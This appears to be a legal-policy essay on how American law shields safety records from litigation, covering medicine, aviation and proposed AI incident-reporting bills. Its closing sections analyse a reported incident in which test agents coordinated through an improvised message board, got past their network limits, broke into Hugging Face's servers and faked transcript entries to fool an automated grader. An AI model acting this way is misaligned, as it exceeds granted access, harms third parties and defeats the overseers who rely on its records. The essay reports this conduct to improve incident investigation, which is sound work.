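Barring juries from using a written warning can make people less afraid to write one. American law does this for some safety records, mostly in medicine and transport. Some of these rules keep a record secret, while others let anyone read it but limit its use in court. They are separate from attorney-client privilege.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

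After Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966, Anne Bredice, who administered his estate, sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. A judge of the District Court for the District of Columbia refused her request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). He thought doctors would stop criticizing each other constructively if they feared that "one doctor's suggestion will be used as a denunciation of a colleague's conduct". His ruling gave rise to the *self-critical analysis privilege*. The privilege was qualified, so a plaintiff who showed exceptional need could still get the minutes.

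In *Gillman v. United States*, decided the following year, a widow pointed out that the hospital held all the evidence, and that statements taken soon after her husband's death would be more accurate than later memories. The judge called this a "dilemma of both sides being right". He let her have what staff had told an inquiry about the events, but not the inquiry's conclusions.

The privilege had little success outside hospitals. In December 1988 Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on deck, and he blamed oil from a leaking mooring device. The shipping company withheld most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee from the previous year, and Dowling lost at trial. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit gave him a new trial and ordered the company to produce the minutes, holding that the privilege does not cover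 voluntary, routine safety reviews from before an accident.

The judges expected companies to keep holding such reviews anyway, because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. They also doubted that the reviews were usually confidential. The minutes could show whether the company knew about the leak, considered it dangerous and told anyone to fix it.

Companies can keep holding safety reviews, as the judges expected, without keeping records that a plaintiff like Dowling could read. GM's engineers kept meeting about the ignition switch, but many of them stopped taking notes.

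The judges treated post-accident investigations differently because they thought fear of disclosure was more likely to stifle them. They did not disagree with an earlier ruling that had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. In *Bradley v. Melroe Co* (1992), the District Court for the District of Columbia noted that courts had recognised the privilege for manufacturers that study accidents to prevent more of them. But the Ninth Circuit has since stated that it never recognised the privilege, and other appeals courts have also been reluctant to recognise it. Doctors have stronger protection, because most states protect medical peer review by statute, according to a ruling published by Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

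Patel's objection to the triage model was voluntary and came before any accident, so a court that followed *Dowling* would order the company to produce it.

### Patient safety work product

Congress gave hospitals stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can sign up with a *patient safety organization*, an outside body that collects reports of errors and near-misses and looks for patterns. Reports and analyses that the hospital prepares for this body and sends to it become *patient safety work product*.

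Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody can subpoena this material or use it as evidence in a civil case, and regulators can't demand it. The hospital must keep it confidential and may not punish an employee who reports in good faith. One of the exceptions lets a judge release the material for a criminal trial after reading it in private, if it contains evidence of a crime and the court can't reasonably get it elsewhere.

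The Act does not protect medical records, bills or other original records, or anything the hospital collected separately. Sending a copy to the patient safety organization does not change that. The health department's rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), adds that hospitals can usually use the original records to meet their other reporting duties. Courts still argue about which records are protected. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida have refused to protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

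Only licensed healthcare providers can create this protected material, so the Act would cover the hospital in the triage example but not the triage company. The hospital could report the model's misses to its patient safety organization, which could then alert other hospitals. But the duty of confidentiality might make it harder to send the same report to the triage company. The hospital should first record the facts of each miss in an ordinary file, so it can warn the company without breaking the law.

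### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

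The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing reports.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The FAA can still record the violation. These rules don't stop injured passengers from using the reports, though reports without names would be of little use to them.

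Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report safety problems to a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. Crash victims' lawyers have asked for these reports. A federal judge gave them a qualified privilege after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but another judge declined to do so after a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006. Congress has since stopped the FAA from releasing such reports to the public, though that law does not settle whether an airline must produce them in a lawsuit.

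### Accident board reports and later repairs

The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes its findings, but 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) bars anyone from using any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The Board's rules define this report as the one that gives the probable cause, and treat its investigators' factual reports as separate documents that courts can admit. A victim's family can therefore use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage and hire an expert to explain them, but can't tell the jury what the Board concluded.

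This rule suits disputes between companies rather well. Everyone can learn from the analysis, including the companies' partners and competitors, and the Board stays out of arguments about who should pay.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits what plaintiffs can prove with repairs made after an injury. Suppose a patient dies at night and the triage company then stops running the model overnight. The family can't use that change to prove that the company was negligent or that the model was defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that switching the model off was impossible. The rule doesn't stop them from learning about the change in discovery, and courts disagree about whether the rule covers the investigation that led to the change.

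Most federal appeals courts apply Rule 407 only to the defendant's own precautions, which leaves a gap when several companies are involved. If the hospital puts a nurse on triage at night after the death, a family suing the triage company could probably tell the jury about it, and the hospital's precaution could count against the company.

| Protection | What it covers | Who can't use the material | What stays open |
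|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege | Confidential analysis, in courts that recognise the privilege | Opponents in a lawsuit | Facts, and in most courts routine reviews before an accident |
| Patient safety work product | What a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organization | Nearly everyone, including regulators | Medical records and other original records |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports to NASA | FAA enforcement staff | Accidents, crimes and evidence from other sources |
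| 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) | The Board's accident reports | Both sides in a damages suit | Reading the report, and using investigators' factual reports |
| Rule 407 | Repairs after an injury | Anyone trying to prove negligence or a defect | Discovery, and use for other purposes |

### Does protection increase reporting or safety?

In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. The increase is far too large to be chance, but the same law also made reporting compulsory and there was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the protection contributed. The number of reports also doesn't show whether flying became safer.

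The evidence from American hospitals is less encouraging. *Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general, surveyed 600 randomly chosen hospitals, and 79% replied. Over half worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But these were the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to join, and the study did not compare patient safety at those hospitals with safety at others.

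The HHS inspector general returned to the subject in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) and concluded that the programme had fallen short nationally. Investigators interviewed outside experts and staff from five patient safety organizations and four hospitals, and used a survey that 74 of the 108 organizations had answered. Of the 44 that worked with hospitals, only three sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organization said it collected 500,000 a year.

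Part of the problem was that some hospitals did not believe the privilege would hold up in court, and some feared the health department would punish them for what they reported. In March 2026 HHS OIG marked as implemented its recommendation to clarify how the government may use the data. It is too early to know whether this has reassured hospitals.

Patient safety has barely changed. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Each figure came from the records of fewer than 800 patients, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. The Act may have had no effect, or it may have helped while other things got worse.

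Staff may also never record the events that the Act is meant to encourage them to report. Hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm that reviewers from the HHS inspector general's office found. A privilege for reports sent outside the hospital can do little about harm that those systems miss. Compulsory reporting hasn't solved the problem either. In July 2025, the inspector general's office found a large gap between the harm that regulators expected hospitals to report and what hospitals reported.

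A comparison between states would be stronger evidence. In 1999 the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared state laws on doctors' peer review and found no sign that stronger protection led hospitals to take more disciplinary action. Her finding is a reason not to assume that secrecy produces candour, but disciplinary action is a crude measure of candour because doctors can criticize each other frankly without disciplining anyone.

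Legal protection can probably increase reporting if people trust it, but there is little good evidence that protection makes anyone safer. No study seems to have tested whether it would lead an AI company's staff to write down more objections.

### Splitting the triage objection

Legal protection that makes Patel willing to write an objection can also keep that objection from a patient's family. Patient advocates told the inspector general's investigators that hospitals may misuse the 2005 Act by reporting an event solely to keep it from the family. The investigators did not establish whether this happens. It would be hard to detect because the family would not know what to ask for.

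The usual compromise is the one in *Gillman*: facts stay open to discovery, and the law protects opinions and recommendations. Patel's objection contains both.

| Part of the record | Fact or analysis? | Would the family get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed 20 of 500 emergencies | Fact | Yes |
| The companies had agreed on a limit of 1% | Fact | Yes |
| Nurses may not check every patient at night | A doubt about a fact | Unclear |
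| The launch should wait | Recommendation | No |
| Grant read the objection before approving the launch | Fact | Unclear, because it reveals the objection |

The family would still have a decent case for negligence, because they could prove the 4% miss rate and the 1% limit. They could also get the hospital's staffing records and discover that nobody was checking patients at night. But they might never learn that Patel had raised the problem with the company before the launch. Knowing that could win them punitive damages rather than just an ordinary award.

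The compromise works better for analysis written after an accident than for warnings written before a launch. After an accident, the facts are in medical charts and computer logs, and an investigator's opinion about them comes too late to have prevented the harm. A warning given before a launch is one of the events a court has to examine. Lawmakers should therefore probably protect analysis written after an incident but leave earlier objections available to courts, which is close to the distinction the judges made in *Dowling*.

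That would leave Patel's employer afraid of the objection. A legislature could reduce the fear without hiding anything by barring punitive damages based on an objection that a named executive answered in writing, with reasons, before the launch. In the earlier calculation, an ignored objection raised the triage company's expected cost from $100,000 to $400,000. Under this rule, the expected cost would stay at $100,000 if an executive had answered the objection, and the company would save money by reducing the danger.

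Some families would lose punitive damages under this rule even though the executive's answer was poor. To limit that, judges would need the power to disregard an answer that no reasonable person could have given.

### Proposals for AI incident reports

American AI companies still have a lot of freedom not to report dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, companies are reluctant to share incidents because they fear liability. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of people who want more reports,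 not a measured finding.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) supports more such reporting but points out that a candid account of what engineers knew would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

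A bill in Congress addresses this directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, according to PolicyRisk.

The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report certain dangerous behaviour or capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. Nobody could use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it, or obtain either in discovery for such a case. Governments could use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not to regulate or punish the developer for anything else.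 A developer would remain liable for whatever others could prove from independent evidence.

This is a version of the usual compromise, but protection depends on why someone wrote a document rather than on whether it contains facts or opinions. Even if the bill covered the triage model, Patel's objection would still be available to the family because Patel wrote it to delay a launch, while an engineer's candid explanation written only for the Commerce Department would be protected. A company could exploit this by putting its frankest analysis only in the report.

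The bill also protects only the developer that reports. As worded, it does not stop someone from using the report against a deployer. A developer could tell the government that a deployer had ignored a warning, and that report might later be used in a lawsuit against the deployer. The deployer would need its own dated record of what the developer had told it.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would set up a confidential channel for incident reports and override some state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including parts of California's SB 53. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill invites reports from the public without protecting whistleblowers.

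In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they must disclose incidents, but it specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). In November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company's blog, so this needs confirmation. Even if it is accurate, advice to federal agencies would not stop an injured person from suing.

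The task force also discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

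Some state bills would protect the company rather than its records. California's SB 813 would have offered legal protection to developers that voluntarily submitted to outside testing panels. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill stalled and that the nonprofit Fathom, which backed it, planned to try again in 2026 with a different form of protection. In Illinois, OpenAI supports SB 3444, which would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect a developer only if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

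The Illinois condition could discourage candour. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so a developer that left a written warning unanswered could lose its shield entirely. A cautious lawyer would have even more reason to tell testers to phone instead of writing.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages. Those lawsuits would depend on internal records that a broad legal shield would hide.

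Researchers have mostly proposed measures narrower than immunity. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance institute, recommends pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports, combined with independent investigations of serious incidents and compulsory reporting of near-misses. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls for stronger incentives for voluntary reports in Europe, where OpenAI left one incident unreported in May 2026, possibly because the duty to report was unclear.

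A trial programme is sensible because the evidence is weak, and its designers should think carefully about who receives the reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI incident hub partly inspired by the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots trusted that system more once the reports went to NASA, which could not suspend their licences. Under Moran's bill, reports would go to the Commerce Department, which could also fine a developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules.

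## Preserving and examining records after an incident

Legal protection for a candid record is of little use if nobody keeps the record or examines it properly. The best-documented AI example so far is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Instead, they cooperated, got online and broke into Hugging Face's servers without any person telling them to.

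### The signals before the break-in

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this three times beforehand, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside an internal store of software packages. The team also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

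On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the package store. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new store was running by 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, collected its credentials and copied private data and code.

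OpenAI concedes that in early July the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But its responders had identified the board eight days before the security incident, and another team had seen it in May. Similarly, before BP's Macondo blowout, various people knew of risks that nobody had considered together.

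OpenAI has not said whether anyone tried to tell those leaders. If nobody did, the company needed a rule about what staff must escalate. If somebody did and the leaders did not understand the warning, it needed a better explanation of why it was dangerous for agents to leave each other notes. The messages that staff sent in May and June would probably show which happened.

The on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, but stopping it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, and agents it launched after the restart attacked Hugging Face. To prevent it, somebody also had to realise that the agents had been cooperating and getting online, and that they might find another way to do both.

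### Each company had half the evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had carried it out. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its package store again, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked credentials that OpenAI asked about, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, according to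 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the internet address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

A week had passed since the intrusion ended. The companies needed to compare Hugging Face's record of the attack with OpenAI's record of the attackers. If they had exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and credentials on 17 July, they might have found the match three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but there was still time to protect OpenAI, whose agents took control of more of its own systems on 19 July.

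### What survived

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe records that OpenAI kept. These include a copy of the main July message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They estimate that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

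The agents falsified some of these records. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake entries. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent managed at least once to make it look as though a command had produced a result that it had not. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Many agents also tried to rewrite older entries, apparently without success.

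The message board's contents are slightly less certain, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed old messages, but cannot rule it out. A hash of the copy would show only that nobody had altered it since 20 July. To detect earlier changes, OpenAI would have needed to send a hash of each day's records to a system that the agents could not reach.

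Hugging Face's own log is valuable for the same reason. An agent that faked its transcript at OpenAI would also have had to alter Hugging Face's record of what reached its servers.

The records have a bigger gap before 6 July, the period in which staff noticed the first signals. OpenAI preserved the storage of the old package store, but it told the investigators that the rebuild had erased the messages on the earlier board. Both can be true if the preserved storage still contains the messages and only the new store started empty. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

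### Three people and six days

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, the evaluator that also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined as METR's contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence:

| Visit | What the investigators had | How complete it was |
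|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and more time with the message board | OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them |

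After the first visit, the investigators proposed collecting a wider set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. That was a reasonable choice in a busy week, but because of it the findings nearly omitted that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. The investigators learned this only on their third visit.

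OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. It said the period started on 26 June because agents first obtained administrator access to the package store that day, and ended on 13 July because that was the date of their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the late-May observation and the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July fall within the dates, but the two sides had agreed that OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. As a result, these outside investigators did not examine why the warnings failed to reach the people in charge.

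The investigators' tools were another weakness. Nobody could read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the work but did not pay the investigators. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

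OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators could describe these terms, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. Few investigators are so open about this pressure, which any examiner who depends on a company's invitation will feel to some degree.

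The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to check key findings, but OpenAI describes the firm as one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers, so OpenAI might be able to withhold some of CrowdStrike's working papers in a lawsuit.

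### The attorneys general

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These include everything about the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, material on earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, and any notes that agents left for later versions of themselves.

The tenth category, the most relevant to anyone who objected, covers "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. An engineer's unanswered chat message from May could fall within it. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to court sanctions, and demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

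The letter accuses OpenAI of "alarming misconduct", which is an allegation, not a finding, and relies partly on press reports with unnamed sources. But a request to preserve records doesn't require proof of wrongdoing, and it is most useful before anyone knows which records matter.

A subpoena is stronger than a request to keep documents because it orders the recipient to hand them over. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. It seeks all potentially relevant documents, data and information to establish whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. It could cover the internal messages that the METR and Redwood investigators did not examine. But OpenAI's staff will probably be less forthcoming with the attorney general, who could take the company to court, than they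 were with Wijk and colleagues.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI already had plans for AI safety incidents. It described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff in answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November 2025. On-call staff did respond in July 2026, so the weakness was in the steps they were required to take next.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The technical report adds that OpenAI will settle who decides about isolating systems and coordinating notices to affected outsiders. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

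That last rule requires the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so if OpenAI had classed it as severe, the responders would have had to pause the run. A tired person at 3 a.m. may prefer the lower category, so OpenAI should require whoever lets a run continue to write down their reasons and whom they told.

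OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks and knew what to look for. An earlier alert would not have helped much if the responders had again decided to let the run continue.

The rules for telling outsiders about incidents are less settled. In September, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also run a message board on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI had treated the break-in as a security incident but saw the wiki activity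 as more like a research finding.

OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misalignment incidents, including those in training and testing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure has limits. But under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it.

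The disclosure deadline depends on the date of awareness. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when it found the link to Hugging Face, it had until 25 July. If the compromise of its own package store on 5 July counted as a serious breach, the deadline was 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. A disclosure rule should therefore define awareness, for instance as when any responder confirms that an agent has got past its restrictions.

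### A procedure for the next incident

Two companies could agree on most of the following steps in their contract, before they have anything to argue about.

**1. The company should start the litigation hold on the first day.** A named lawyer should tell staff in writing what to keep, and the IT department should switch off automatic deletion for them. Each recipient should confirm receipt, and only the lawyer should be able to lift the hold. The hold should cover chats, phones, test settings, model versions and alerts that staff dismissed. The 11 categories from the attorneys general are a decent checklist. When someone leaves, the company must keep their accounts.

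A hold can't recover messages that have already been deleted. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, a message sent on 26 May is deleted by 25 June, and a hold issued on 20 July comes 25 days too late. If the company kept chats for 90 days, the message would survive until 24 August. Companies that test dangerous capabilities should probably keep the relevant chats for at least 90 days.

Responders also need to contain the damage, which may mean wiping infected machines. They should copy each machine's data first if they can do so without letting the attack continue.

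**2. Each company can hold a sealed copy of the other's records.** The records may contain secrets the companies would not want to share, such as Hugging Face's passwords or OpenAI's training methods. Each company can encrypt its records, give the other the encrypted copy and its hash, and give the key to an outside examiner. Neither company can then read the other's secrets or replace one of its own files without being detected.

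**3. Write one timeline and list the disagreements in it.** OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). That was useful cooperation, but a joint timeline would also show where the accounts differ and which record might settle the point. For this incident, some of the entries might be:

| Date | Open question | What the accounts give | Record to check |
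|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Why did the run continue? | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | Their notes and messages |
| 6 July | Do the earlier messages survive? | OpenAI preserved the old storage, but the rebuild cleared the board | The preserved storage |
| 11 July | When did agents first run a command at Hugging Face? | 16:07 UTC in OpenAI's report. An agent's reasoning that OpenAI quotes gives 17:24, possibly for a later command | Hugging Face's server logs |
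| 11 July | What did the agents want? | Mainly answers to the test, according to OpenAI. Mainly information about the grader, according to Wijk and colleagues | The transcripts |
| 20 July | Who discovered the link? | The attorneys general credit Hugging Face's detection. OpenAI also points to its own alert of 19 July | That day's messages between the companies |

Some of these differences may disappear after an hour's work. The agents' motive matters more, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were targeting the grader.

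Companies should date every correction and keep the old text. Hugging Face's post of 16 July still describes the attacker's model as unknown, which is now out of date but correctly shows what the company knew that day. Two documents OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly in their judgements. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting a fault. If OpenAI has settled on one wording, it should add a dated note to the other document.

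**5. The companies should appoint an examiner whom neither controls.** They should choose the person or firm together, before any incident, and share the cost. The examiner should set the period to be examined, see both companies' records and be able to question staff. Each company could ask for redactions, but the examiner should decide whether to make them, and publish a list of what was left out and why. In the triage example, the developer and the triage company could name a hospital safety engineer in advance, so that a month of negotiation over access would not delay the investigation of a patient's death.

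### How air accident investigators involve companies

The US National Transportation Safety Board has long drawn on companies' knowledge without letting them run its investigations. After a crash, it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to become *parties*. These usually include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by right.

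The parties send technical specialists, who join groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, each led by a Board investigator. The parties help to establish the facts, check draft factual reports for errors and can submit their own proposed findings, but only the Board analyses the evidence and decides the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, and parties may not release information about the investigation without the Board's permission.

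| | Air accident | METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Board decides | The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, and OpenAI set the dates |
| Access to evidence | The Board can issue subpoenas | The investigators asked and OpenAI decided |
| The company's staff | Work on the facts under a Board investigator | Supplied data and answered questions |
| Publication | The Board decides, within legal limits | The investigators published, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

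The Board can also punish a party that mishandles evidence. In December 2010, an American Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Airline technicians downloaded data from the flight recorder before handing it over. The Board found nothing missing or altered but still removed American from the investigation. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines door-plug blowout after Boeing discussed unreleased details with reporters.

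The party system creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer that helps explain a crash may also have to pay for it. In a study for the Board about 25 years ago, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned about this and recommended that the Board use independent experts more. Victims' families can't be parties, although they have as much at stake as anyone. The system works tolerably well mainly because the Board has its own investigators and legal powers, and because litigants can't use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

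No comparable body investigates AI incidents in the United States. METR has called for independent investigations into root causes, with much deeper access than it had in July. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to search training data for similar incidents, and might remove parts of the data to see how a model's behaviour changes. Investigators can do much of this only on the developer's computers and with its engineers' help, so something like the party system would suit AI better than an investigation that excludes the company.

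A contract can create a small version of it for two companies that already work together, but would not cover everyone the agents reached in July. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another service, which OpenAI has not named. People in that position may have no contract with the developer, and only a public investigator could give them a place in the inquiry.
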